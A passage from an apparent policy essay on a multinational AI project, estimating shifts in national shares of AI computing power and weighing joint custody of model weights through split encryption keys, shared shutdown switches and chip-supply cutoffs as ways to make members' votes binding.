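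Shares of computing power could change very quickly because the total is growing fast. It has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up 70 percent of the total. A country with 52 percent of the world's capacity would fall to 34 percent in a year if it got only 26 percent of the new chips. Growth may be slowing, since Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, the country would fall to 34 percent if it got 22 percent of the new chips.

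Nothing like this has happened to the leading country. The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and it took 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026. This suggests that annual reviews would be frequent enough to track national shares, and that the member with the most votes is the most likely to gain more. Policy could change that. Anthropic, which favours tighter controls on chip exports to China, describes one scenario for 2028 in which democracies have a commanding lead and another in which China is close behind.

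National totals can also hide a sudden change, because most countries' chips are spread across many companies and could be pooled. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China has 15 percent of the total and gathers two-thirds of that into one national effort, which would have about as much computing power as OpenAI. A member could do the same without buying any chips, so a formula based on national totals would not reflect the change.

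### Can joint custody make votes bind?

A member far ahead of the others might ignore a vote. Forethought's 2025 report left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage. MacAskill later proposed enforcing them through joint custody, in which no member can run the project's best model or its data centres without the others.

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that a chosen number of pieces recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The four members could encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and split the key into 100 pieces, distributed in proportion to votes, with 65 needed to recover it. A would start with 52 pieces and need at least D's 13, just as it does in a vote. After each review, the members would encrypt the model with a new key, distribute new pieces and destroy the old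 copy. If A secretly kept the old copy and its old pieces, it would still need only one partner to decrypt that copy.

If any member could use the data centres' shutdown switches alone, D would have a veto over the whole project with 13 percent of the votes. The switches could instead require agreement from members who together hold more than 35 percent, the share that blocks a major decision.

Custody has weaknesses that better cryptography would not remove. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy it then. Half of the computing power in MacAskill's plan would be on American soil. Splitting the key also would not stop a member from training a new model on other chips. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the American government would be promising to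 restrain chips that it does not own. The project's secrets also may not stay valuable for long. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Control over new chips might be a stronger form of custody than control over old ones. Suppose a leader with 72 percent of the world's computing power broke the agreement, and its partners cut off its supply of new chips. If everyone else's capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the leader's share would fall to 44 percent after one year and 19 percent after two. The threat depends on the partners controlling production that the leader cannot replace. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign chipmakers could end if the United States built its own industry, or once it had enough chips to develop AGI. In the second case, a cutoff that took a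 year to reduce the American share would work too slowly.
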